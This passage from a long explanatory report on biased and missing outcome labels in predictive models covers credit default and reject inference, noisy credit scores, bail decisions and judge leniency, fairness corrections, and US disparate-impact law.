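In these data, police re-arrested 42% of the Black people and 29% of the others. If both groups reoffended equally often, Black reoffenders must have been about 1.5 times as likely to be arrested as other reoffenders. The drug figures above imply a ratio of nearly 3, the comparison with victims' reports of violence implies about 1.2, and the 16-state incidents imply about 0.75. A full correction might therefore be reasonable for a tool that mostly predicts drug arrests, but would probably go too far for one that predicts violence.

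## What do repayment records say about people who were never given a loan?

Lenders can see from their own accounts whether each payment arrived, without relying on victims' reports or police patrols. To turn those accounts into a label, a lender chooses how late a payment must be to count as a default and how long to watch for one. A common rule in the United States counts people as defaulting if they fall at least 90 days behind within 24 months. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tried several definitions to find signs that someone would default on a mortgage. Counting a single missed credit card payment identified more of the eventual defaulters, but also flagged many people who went on to pay their mortgages.

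Default is a more reliable label than a manager's rating or an arrest. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the borrower, and a lender sees every payment on its own loans, whatever neighbourhood the borrower lives in. The label is less reliable when it comes from a credit bureau, a company that compiles people's borrowing records, because some lenders don't report to the bureaus and payments missed on their loans may not be recorded.

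Default also depends on the terms of the loan. Repaying $10,000 over three years costs about $313 a month at 8% interest and $392 at 24%. Someone who can spare $350 a month will repay the loan at 8% but fall behind at 24%. If a lender charges the higher rate because a model rated the person as risky, the model has helped cause the default it predicted. Timing also matters, because a borrower who loses a job in month 3 may default within the window, while one who loses it in month 30 will count as a good customer.

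*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had a debt at least 90 days overdue on their credit report. Income and wealth accounted for at most 10 to 35% of such gaps between people of different races, parental incomes and hometowns. The most common overdue debts were phone, television, electricity and gas bills, followed by medical bills, so a "default" in a credit file often doesn't involve a loan.

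### Default, profit and the borrower's interest

A lender usually cares about profit, which default measures only roughly. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) assumes an average small loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If 20% of such loans default and the lender recovers half of what the defaulters owe, it makes about $21 per loan. If it recovers nothing, it loses about $23 per loan. Two groups of borrowers with the same default rate can therefore be worth very different amounts to the lender, depending on how much it recovers from those who default.

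The choice of outcome can also decide whether lending looks biased. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. They compared loan outcomes among applicants who had only just been approved. They found no sign of bias on the short-run measure that the company used to judge its examiners, but on long-run profit, which the company cared about more, they found bias against immigrants and older people. They also found that choosing applicants by their predicted long-run profit could remove this bias and earn the lender more money.

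Long-run profit does not measure borrowers' welfare. A borrower who repays by skipping meals or taking out another loan counts as a success for the lender under either measure.

### Estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid

These measures exist only for people who got a loan. Reject inference estimates the missing outcomes, based on assumptions about why they are missing. According to *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007), many researchers think the main problem is a missing variable that affected both the lender's decision and repayment, while practitioners often treat it as a problem of missing data.

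Lenders may act on facts missing from the file, as judges do when they notice how defendants behave in court. When they do, accepted applicants are a poor guide to rejected applicants whose files look the same. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment over an unpaid debt.

The main methods deal with the missing outcomes in different ways:

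- *Reweighting* gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If people under 25 are 40% of applicants but only 10% of those accepted, each accepted person under 25 counts four times.
- *Hard cutoff augmentation* uses a model trained on accepted applicants to score the rejected ones, then labels everyone above a chosen risk as a defaulter.
- *Parceling* groups people by score and assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones in the same group. If 10% of the accepted applicants in a group defaulted, the lender might label a random 15% of the rejected ones as defaulters.
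- *The Heckman model* has one equation for acceptance and another for default, and allows the unexplained parts of the two to be related. It can therefore allow for facts that staff knew and the file omits.

Lenders can rarely check these methods, but Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some loans at random. These loans showed how applicants repaid, including those Monedo would normally have rejected. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid.

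| Method | Main assumption about rejected applicants | Ranking accuracy | Defaults among those the model would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | They behave like accepted applicants with the same file | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | None would have repaid | 66.8% | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | The existing model scores them correctly | 80.3% | 24.6% |
| Parceling | They are riskier by an amount the lender can guess | 80.4% | 24.0% |
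| Heckman model (two-step) | Hidden influences on acceptance and default follow an assumed pattern | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | Similar accepted applicants can represent them | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | A model can label some of them reliably | 81.7% | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter was by far the most damaging method. Monedo had accepted only 20 to 40% of applicants, so it had turned away many people who would have repaid. Most of the other methods were hardly better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

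Bias-aware self-learning, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed, performed best. It labels only some of the rejected applicants, and keeps the labeling step separate from the model that scores new applicants. It would have prevented about 2 defaults in every 100 loans. In their simulations, it helped when lenders accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, and the Heckman model did better only when hidden information had changed more than 20% of the decisions. Monedo made its decisions automatically, which may explain why the Heckman model added so little there.

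Rejected applicants matter more when a lender tests its model. In one simulation, testing on accepted applicants alone gave an estimated default rate of 1.4% among the people the model approved, when the true rate was 21%. Kozodoi and colleagues propose including rejected applicants in the test. Their method gives each one a probability of default, taken for example from the lender's current model, then repeatedly draws outcomes and averages the results. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in estimated ranking accuracy from about 12 percentage points to 1. They estimate that using the method to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8%.

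Earlier studies disagree about how much harm it does to ignore rejected applicants. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) found that a model trained on accepted applicants classified people almost as accurately as one trained on all applicants. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* (Barakova, Glennon and Palvia) found a significant effect on the accuracy of forecasts. Both findings can be true, because a model may rank people in nearly the right order and still predict far too few defaults.

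### Scores that are less accurate for some groups

Barakova and colleagues also tested a common industry shortcut, which is to look at how rejected applicants repaid other loans. Someone who can't get a mortgage may still have a car loan or a credit card. Blattner and Nelson used this approach to compare the accuracy of credit scores between groups. They linked anonymous records for 50 million Americans from TransUnion, a credit bureau, to data on income, race and mortgage lending.

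For both accepted and rejected mortgage applicants, they checked whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within 24 months. This assumes that people who default on such debts would also tend to default on a mortgage, which was true of the applicants who did get mortgages. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 86.3% of the time among non-minority applicants, but 80.5% among minority applicants. The figures were 86.8% for higher-income applicants and 78.7% for the lowest-income quarter. (Blattner and Nelson inferred race from names and addresses, so they will have misclassified some people.)

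Blattner and Nelson tested whether scoring models are less accurate for minority applicants because they are trained mostly on other people's data, or because the law prevents them from using race. They built their own models from up to 219 facts in credit files, training a separate model for each group and then giving the groups equal weight in a single model. Neither change did much to close the gap in accuracy.

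Differences in the length and content of files accounted for more of the accuracy gap, 46% for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. The score ranked people correctly 72% of the time when they had only one or two accounts, compared with 85% when they had 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have a past default or no mortgage, and scores were less accurate for people with either.

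The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past default, and Blattner and Nelson are less sure of its cause. They suggest that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, so even a complete and accurate record of their past would be less useful for predicting their future.

A thin credit file can also stay thin, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one. The next lender will then know just as little about them.

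### How noise affects approvals

Less accurate scores can put a group at a disadvantage even if its members are as creditworthy as everyone else. Suppose creditworthiness has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and each person's score is their true value plus random noise. The noise has a variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. If both the true values and the noise follow a normal distribution, the lender's best estimate of a person's creditworthiness is

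score ÷ (1 + noise variance).

A score of 1 therefore gives an estimate of 0.8 in group A but 0.5 in group B. The lender trusts group B's scores less, so it moves its estimate closer to the average.

If the lender approves people with an estimate above 0.5, an applicant in group A needs a score above 0.625. A group A applicant whose true value is 1 has a 77% chance of approval, because they are rejected only if the noise lowers their score by at least 0.375. An equally creditworthy applicant in group B needs a score above 1 and has a 50% chance of approval.

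| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| *Cutoff of 0.5* | | |
| All applicants approved | 29% | 24% |
| Approved if true value is 1 | 77% | 50% |
| *Cutoff of −0.5* | | |
| All applicants approved | 71% | 76% |
| Approved if true value is −1 | 23% | 50% |

With the lower cutoff, the average applicant qualifies, so moving estimates towards the average now helps group B. The overall gap reverses, but much of the difference comes from loans to people who shouldn't qualify. A person with a true value of −1 has a 50% chance of approval in group B and 23% in group A.

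More accurate scores would therefore raise group B's approvals at a strict lender and reduce them at a lenient one. At the strict lender, if the noise in group B's scores fell to group A's level, the chance of approval would rise from 50% to 77% for people in group B with a true value of 1, but fall from 16% to 11% for those with a true value of 0.

### What equal accuracy would change

Blattner and Nelson built a larger model of this kind to estimate the effect of noise on real mortgage approvals. To do so, they had to work out how much lenders knew about applicants beyond their credit scores. If lenders can tell risky applicants from safe ones, the borrowers they only just approve should default more often than their average borrower. To find borrowers who were only just approved, Blattner and Nelson used government reviews of whether banks were serving poorer areas. Banks approve more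 loans there shortly before a review, so the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have rejected.

According to the model, the noise in scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. If the scores had been equally accurate, the approval rate for minority applicants would have been 8 percentage points higher, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that increase would have come from correcting mistaken rejections.

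Low-income applicants would have gained only 0.8 points. More accurate scores would also have identified some of the low-income applicants whom lenders were approving by mistake. According to the paper's summary, equal accuracy would roughly halve the disparities for disadvantaged groups, but the approval disparity would shrink that much only for minority applicants. The estimates assume that mortgage lenders compete perfectly, that risk and noise follow normal distributions, and that the groups' actual differences in default risk stay the same.

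Bakker and colleagues found a different kind of error in credit scores. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind on a debt within four years, so the score understated the difference in risk between the groups. Bakker and colleagues contrast this with the 2024 version of the paper they cite, which found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants, a narrower group than everyone with a credit file.

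Noise in the scores could produce part of this pattern, because people with a given noisy score tend to be closer to their group's average risk than the score suggests. If one group has a higher average risk, a larger share of its members will default at any given score. Correcting the scores so that 650 meant the same risk for everyone would then lower the scores of many Black borrowers, including some who would have repaid.

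### Rent, bills and bank accounts

If thin files cause much of the noise, an obvious remedy is to add information to them. A recent immigrant may have repaid loans for 20 years in another country and still have an empty American credit file. Credit Slips' *New Year, New Data in Your Credit Score* (2022) notes that the idea of alternative scoring data came up repeatedly in reports, news stories and draft bills in Congress in 2021. Experian, another credit bureau, then began adding "buy now, pay later" loans to its reports. Other candidates include rent, household bills and cash flow (the money entering and leaving a bank account).

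New data do not automatically help the people with the least accurate scores. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that traditional credit files often omit, but the accuracy gap did not narrow. They suggest that bank account data might do better, but did not test this. They also cite a warning from Fuster and colleagues that more flexible models could reduce approvals for disadvantaged groups, because a model that better identifies people likely to repay will also better identify people likely to default.

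Who gains from adding rent and bill records to credit files depends on which payments the records include. Credit files already contain many unpaid phone and electricity bills, because the companies pass them to debt collectors. Adding on-time payments would help a careful tenant who has never had a loan, but adding more missed payments would mostly lower scores. Bakker and colleagues' figures suggest that this would happen more often to Black people and people from poor families.

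Cash-flow data could show whether someone has enough money left each month to make a payment, which is closer to what a lender wants to know than the number of accounts in a credit file. But it can't predict a sudden illness or redundancy, and if unstable earnings explain part of the accuracy gap, that part may remain even with the new data.

### Earnest and school default rates

Education is a more contentious addition because it can describe an applicant by what other people did. Earnest, an American student loan company, used the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Suppose two applicants have the same income and have never missed a payment, but one attended a college with a default rate of 3% and the other a college with a rate of 15%. A model that uses this feature will give the second applicant a lower score because former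 students of that college defaulted more often.

On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement over Earnest's lending practices (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025). The *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest used the cohort default rate in its model for refinancing student loans until September 2017, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit breaking the law. The case relied partly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose implementing rule, Regulation B, changed in 2026.

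The feature may have helped to predict default, since a college's rate partly reflects its former students' finances. But it may add little information about an applicant whose own income and payment history are already in the file. The settlement doesn't report the size of the penalty or how much the feature improved the model's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether leaving the feature out made predictions worse.

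The attorney general also objected to how Earnest had built its models. People had chosen the features and weights in the refinancing model by judgment, and until 2018 staff could override its recommendations, for example to offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. According to the allegations, Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least in part to replicate these decisions. If so, that model had the same weakness as St George's admissions program. It would have learned whom Earnest used to favour, even though the company also had records of who repaid.

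Under the settlement, Earnest may not use school rank or the cohort default rate as inputs, and must test its models every year for unfair effects. The tests matter because a model might infer some of the banned information from facts about an applicant's education that the ban does not cover. Earnest must also keep each applicant's data, the model's prediction, and the repayment history of every loan it makes. Rejected applicants will still have no repayment history to compare with the prediction.

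## How can a faulty target be detected and corrected?

Developers cannot detect faulty labels using only scores computed from those labels. They need either an extra observation or an assumption about what the records leave out. Observations are more convincing but often harder to get.

### Measuring something better

The most direct remedy is to change the label. The hospital algorithm's maker tried this by combining predicted health with predicted cost. In a study of knee pain, patients' own reports provided a better label.

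Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, usually on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade might miss damage inside it.

Researchers tested these explanations on X-rays from 4,172 patients. They trained a model to predict how much knee pain each patient reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give the knee. The model's only input was the X-ray, so its predictions could draw only on what appeared in the image. They then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training.

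| Comparison | Gap in pain scores between Black and other patients |
|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points |
| Patients with the same model score | 6.1 points |

The grade accounted for 9% of the gap in pain and the model's score for 43%, so much of the extra pain seems to come from inside the knee. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, so the model had learned more than to use race, which an X-ray might reveal, as a proxy for pain.

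Using the score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. The researchers couldn't test whether these patients would benefit from surgery, and didn't know what in the pictures the score was based on. The score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. A patient's report of pain is also a proxy, and although it is a good label for finding people in pain, it is a poor one for finding people whom an operation would help.

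If a better measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, collecting it for a random subsample can show how the proxy label goes wrong. The employer in the first section could ask outside assessors, who don't know the managers' ratings, to judge the work of 100 women and 100 men. About 40 of each would turn out to be good workers, and managers would have overlooked about 12 of those women and 4 of those men. This sample would be large enough to suggest bias but too small to measure it well, because the true difference in error rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 37 percentage points.

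### Chance differences between judges

A court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The lenient judges' cases therefore show what happens when a court releases people whom stricter judges would have detained.

Lakkaraju and colleagues, who named the selective labels problem, used differences in leniency between judges to test models, with a method they called *contraction*. Suppose the most lenient judge saw 1,000 defendants and released 900, and a developer wants to know how a model would do if it released 700. The developer takes the 900, removes the 200 whom the model scores as riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 700 got into trouble. If 70 did, the model's failure rate is 7% of the 1,000 cases. A stricter judge who released 700 of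 1,000 similar defendants, 90 of whom got into trouble, did worse than the model, with a failure rate of 9%.

Contraction can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. It also assumes that the model would detain all 100 people whom that judge detained. If the model would have released 40 of them, their outcomes are missing, and the estimate could be wrong by up to four percentage points in either direction.

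*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that contraction addresses how models are tested, and proposes a method for training them. The method adds to the training data cases whose outcomes nobody observed but on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they have relevant knowledge. At St George's, though, selectors could agree because they shared a prejudice, and a model trained this way would learn it.

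Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the random assignment of judges in New York City to study the judges themselves. They first estimated what share of defendants of each race would misbehave before trial if judges released everyone. Suppose that when judges release 70% of White defendants, 11% of those released misbehave, and that this rises to 14% for judges who release 80% and 17% for judges who release 90%. If the trend continues, 20% would misbehave under a judge who released every White defendant.

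With that figure, one can compare how a judge treats people of different races who would behave the same way. The table gives an invented example for one judge.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would misbehave if released (estimated) | 200 | 300 |
| Released | 840 | 745 |
| Released and misbehaved | 120 | 150 |
| Release rate among those who would misbehave | 60% | 50% |
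| Release rate among those who would not | 90% | 85% |

The judge's overall release rates differ by 9.5 points. The gap is 10 points among defendants who would misbehave and 5 points among those who would not, an average of 6.25 points across all defendants. So about two-thirds of the overall gap remains after allowing for the difference in risk.

Arnold and colleagues found the same proportion in New York. A summary of the research, *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions*, adds that 87% of judges released White defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants.

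They then applied the method to algorithms. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), they found that a machine learning model and a simpler regression both discriminated against Black defendants, although neither had race in its training data. They argue that this happens because people who would behave the same way can have systematically different records. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), they measured these differences and removed them from the inputs. This eliminated the discrimination and made the predictions more accurate, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants.

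The estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. If the people whom even those judges detain are much more dangerous than the trend implies, the estimated risk will be too low. The method also fills in only the outcomes that are missing because of detention. If misconduct includes new arrests and police arrest one group more readily, the resulting error in the recorded outcomes remains.

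### How much error would overturn a finding?

Without a better measure or a random assignment of cases, a developer can still ask how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed such a *sensitivity analysis* for risk tools. They supposed that some White defendants had reoffended without being caught, and asked how many it would take to reverse a finding that a tool was fair or unfair. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that police made no mistaken arrests and that the records for Black defendants were accurate.

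Let α be the share of White defendants who are hidden reoffenders. Let N be the share whom police did not re-arrest, and F the share whom police did not re-arrest but the tool rated high risk. The true false positive rate then lies between

(F − α) ÷ (N − α) and F ÷ (N − α).

The tool's actual false alarm rate is lowest if it rated all the hidden reoffenders high risk, because they were wrongly counted as false alarms, and highest if it rated them all low risk.

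In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the false positive rate for White defendants was 23%, and the tool rated 48% of re-arrested White defendants as low risk. Fogliato and colleagues set α at 12%, which makes the White reoffending rate equal to the Black rate. The table applies these figures to 1,000 White defendants, assuming for round numbers that police re-arrested 400 of them.

| Hidden reoffenders | Reoffenders rated low risk | Non-reoffenders rated high risk |
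|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 23% |
| 120, all rated low risk | 60% | 29% |
| 120, rated like those re-arrested | 48% | 16% |
| 120, all rated high risk | 37% | 4% |

In the third row, where Black and White defendants reoffend equally often, the White false positive rate falls to 16%, further below the Black rate than before. Fogliato and colleagues found that for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders, the true disparities would be larger than the recorded ones.

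They also tested the main defence of COMPAS, that a given score means the same risk for both races. Just 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough for the scores to fail the usual statistical test, if all 20 had a score of 8 out of 10. If the hidden reoffenders had to be spread more evenly, it would take 30. (Failing the test shows that a difference is unlikely to be chance, not that it is large.)

The same analysis can also count against a finding of bias. In records from Pennsylvania, a tool the researchers built seemed to overestimate the risk that White offenders would reoffend. In those records, 13,552 White offenders were known to have reoffended. If the police missed another 1,001, only 6.9% of all White reoffenders, that could explain the whole discrepancy.

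This approach can produce ranges too wide to be useful. COMPAS gave a random White defendant who was re-arrested a higher risk score than a random one who wasn't 69% of the time. With 5% hidden reoffenders, the true figure could be from 63% to 76%, and with 12% it could be from 51%, barely better than chance, to 84%. The approach also assumes the direction of the error. That assumption suits drug offences, but in the 16-state records of robbery and assault, police arrested White offenders more often than Black ones, so analysing a tool that predicts those offences would require the opposite assumption.

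Selective labels allow similar bounds. If a lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them defaulted, the default rate for all 1,000 must be between 6%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and 46%, if all of them would have defaulted. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses bounds of this kind to examine whether a model exists that improves accuracy for both groups without increasing the gap between their approval rates.

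Sometimes one model is clearly better than another, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Suppose a lender approved 80% of the applicants with a certain payment history, and 75% of those borrowers defaulted. Then at least 60% of all applicants with that history would default, even if every rejected applicant would have repaid. If this is true in both groups, and these applicants make up the same share of each, a model that rejects them all will be more accurate for both groups than an otherwise identical model that accepts them all. The gap in approval rates between the groups will be the same under either model. The paper gives a general method for constructing such improvements but does not yet apply it to real data.

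### Assuming how the labels went wrong

A developer who makes stronger assumptions can sometimes recover the correct model exactly. Blum and Stangl (2020) showed in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness rule can do this, and so make a model more accurate.

Suppose an employer has records for 3,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group do the job well. The best model possible with the available features recommends half of each group. Of the people it recommends, 80% do the job well, and of those it doesn't recommend, 80% don't. Managers rate the men correctly but overlook 60% of the women who do the job well, whatever their other features.

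| Women | Recommended by best model | Not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job well | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, highly rated | 160 | 40 |
| Do not | 100 | 400 |

The best model recommends 500 women, but only 160 of them have a high rating. It disagrees with 380 of the women's ratings, while a model that rejects every woman disagrees with just 200. A model fitted to the ratings will therefore do best by rejecting every woman.

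If the developer requires *equal opportunity*, the model must recommend the same share of highly rated women as of highly rated men. The best model does this, recommending 80% of each (160 of 200 women and 1,200 of 1,500 men). A model that rejects all women could meet the requirement only by rejecting all men too. It would then differ from 1,700 ratings, compared with 980 for the best model, so the fitting procedure selects the best model.

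For this kind of mislabelling, the best model beats rejecting everyone when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the data, η is the best model's error rate, and ν is the share of the group's positive labels that are wrong. In the example these are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives 0.36. The men's records keep the model from going wrong about women, so the method works best when the disadvantaged group is small. Blum and Stangl proved that if the group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best model's error rate is below a third, equal opportunity recovers the best model as long as not all of the group's positive labels are wrong. This holds even if some of the group's cases are also missing from the data.

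Other fairness rules do less well. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and the best model fails that test here because good women whom managers overlooked count as false positives under the ratings. When successful members of a group are missing from the data, a calibration requirement can even amplify the bias.

Reweighting is a simpler correction. The employer knows, or assumes, that half the women are good, but only 200 of the 1,000 have high ratings. Counting each highly rated woman four times gives 800 positive cases and 800 negative ones. Among the women whom the best model recommends, positive cases now outnumber negative ones by 640 to 340, so a model fitted in the ordinary way will recommend them.

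Reweighting can fail when cases are missing as well as mislabelled. Suppose 200 of 800 women are good, but 400 of the 600 others are missing from the file, and managers overlooked 100 of the good ones. Of the 400 women left, 100 have high ratings, the same 25% as in the full group. The developer therefore sees no reason to change the weights, although half the good women have the wrong label. Jiang and Nachum proposed a more complex reweighting method for biased labels, but Blum and Stangl note that it also does not account for cases that go missing at different rates.

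All these corrections depend on the assumption that the two groups are equally qualified. In the first example, the records would look the same if managers had rated everyone correctly and only 200 of the 1,000 women did the job well. With equal opportunity or reweighting, the classifier would still recommend the same 500 women, but 340 of them would do the job poorly.

Blum and Stangl also assume that managers are equally likely to overlook any good woman. If managers instead overlooked 70% of the good women whom the best model recommends and 20% of the other good women, the model would recommend only 60% of the women rated highly (120 of 200) and would fail the equal opportunity test.

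### Systems that keep shaping their own data

These methods correct a fixed set of records. A lender that retrains its model every month faces a harder problem, because each model determines whose outcomes will be available to train the next one, and the lender's loans can change borrowers' credit scores.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a problem with measuring fairness only among the people a lender accepts. Suppose the lender wants to approve equal shares of the creditworthy applicants in each group. Among those it has approved, the approval rate is always 100%, so this measure shows perfect equality however unfair the lender is.

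Some lenders use a second model to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Its errors have a larger effect on the estimated repayment rate of the group that the lender rejects more often. If the lender rejects 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and the second model overestimates repayment by 10 points among rejected applicants in both, the estimated repayment rate will be 6 points too high for group A and 3 points too high for group B.

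Their algorithm therefore penalises rejecting people who are unlike anyone the lender has accepted before. This pushes the lender to take some chances on unfamiliar applicants, as the exploring model did in hiring. In a lending simulation based on real credit scores, the algorithm reduced the gap in approvals of creditworthy people to 3 points. The gap was 30 to 41 points with four other methods, although three of them were designed to enforce fairness using accepted applicants' outcomes. The lender made less money with the fairer algorithm. It began with 1,000 units and averaged about 1,250, compared with about 1,625 under the other methods. In a simulation of school admissions, the gap was still 12 points, well above the target of 5.

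This approach assumes that everyone has some chance of acceptance. Many lenders use a fixed cutoff instead, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can then fail to correct a lender's mistake. In its example, everyone would repay, but 90% of people are of one type and 10% of another. A lender that starts by accepting only the smaller type sees all of them repay. Each retraining makes the model more confident that this type will repay, and the lender never learns that the other 90% would have repaid too.

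Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst plausible outcomes for rejected applicants. They get the plausible range by limiting how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. For example, if accepted applicants with a certain score repay 60% of the time, and the chance changes by at most 15 points per unit of score, then rejected applicants one unit away must repay between 45% and 75% of the time. Over 400 rounds of simulated lending, the range narrowed to about 8 points on average. The resulting model was closer to one trained on everyone's outcomes than the model from any rival method was.

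A lender with a fixed cutoff cannot learn the 15-point limit from its accepted applicants. It has to either assume a value or approve a few applicants at random and estimate the limit from their repayments. Random approvals cost money, but they provide data where the other methods rely on assumptions.

### Should the prediction drive the decision?

Even a perfect label might not justify using a model. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about them on that prediction. Their main objection is that a good prediction does not show which action would help. One student may be likely to drop out because of poor grades, and another because they plan to move to a different city. A model could correctly give both students the same score, but tutoring would help only the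 first.

Wang and colleagues make six other objections:

- The recorded target differs from what people care about.
- The training data differ from the population the model will judge.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Technical fixes can't remove the causes of disparities between groups.
- A proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation saves.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

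"Against Predictive Optimization" checks its seven objections against eight widely used systems, including COMPAS and the Impact Pro health algorithm, and finds at least partial evidence for each objection in every system. The evidence is stronger for some systems than for others. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, it all comes from studies of similar systems or the researchers' own reasoning. The paper attributes such gaps in direct evidence partly to companies' secrecy.

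They conclude from this that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify a tool before anyone uses it. The burden would be heavier for a tool used to detain people than for one used to advertise holidays.

One reply is that the judges and managers whom these systems would replace lack the same outcome data, so they can't easily learn from wrongly turning someone away. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. The New York research found that most judges there treated equally risky defendants differently by race, which a corrected algorithm could avoid. But it also found discrimination in ordinary algorithms, so replacing judges with an uncorrected model would not solve the problem.

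The reply also answers only some of the objections, because showing that a model may predict better than a person does not show that either should decide by prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest that colleges and research funders could choose at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. This would also show how well people do when the institution would normally have rejected them. Wang and colleagues consider lotteries less suitable for bail, where equal treatment matters more. A court could instead help defendants get to their hearings, which would reduce the need to predict who will miss one.

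## What does the law require of targets and proxies?

An American employer can train a model on its managers' ratings without first proving that they are fair. It has to justify the model only if someone shows that the model's choices disproportionately harm a protected group, which is the first step in a *disparate impact* claim. Such a claim is about effects, while intentional discrimination is a separate wrong called *disparate treatment*.

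The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Duke Power had made a high school education and a general intelligence test conditions of employment. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the requirements. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

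### Three steps, and the target in each

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the statute's steps for deciding a disparate-impact claim. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would do less harm.

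The choice of target matters at the first step because it affects the size of the gap in selection rates. Under a federal rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. In the first section's example, 40% of the men and 32% of the women had high ratings. A model that selected men and women at those rates would just satisfy the rule, even though the two groups worked equally well.

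At the second step, the employer has to show that what the model predicts is related to the job. At the third, the claimant can propose a different target, such as avoidable costs instead of total costs in the hospital case. But whether an alternative is "equally effective" depends on how the court measures effectiveness. In the earlier illness example, a court that measured it against the faulty diagnoses would conclude that the perfect classifier was less effective than the model that found nobody in group B.

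### What the Uniform Guidelines ask of a label

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe how an employer can show that a test is job-related. In the official text, the EEOC (2016) accepts three kinds of study:

- *Criterion-related validity* means that data show the procedure predicts important elements of job performance, or correlates significantly with them.
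- *Content validity* means that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist.
- *Construct validity* means that the procedure measures a characteristic that is important for doing the job well.

Barocas and Selbst pointed out that a model trained on past files doesn't test job skills directly, so an employer can't rely on content validity. If the model predicts performance, the employer needs a criterion-related study. If it predicts a trait such as honesty, the employer has to show both that the score tracks honesty and that honesty matters for important parts of the work.

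The Guidelines also address label bias. Employers should choose measures of performance that reflect critical or important duties, and develop supervisors' rating methods carefully because ratings are subjective. Employers should also examine every measure for factors that would "unfairly alter scores of members of any group", especially when groups differ in measured performance.

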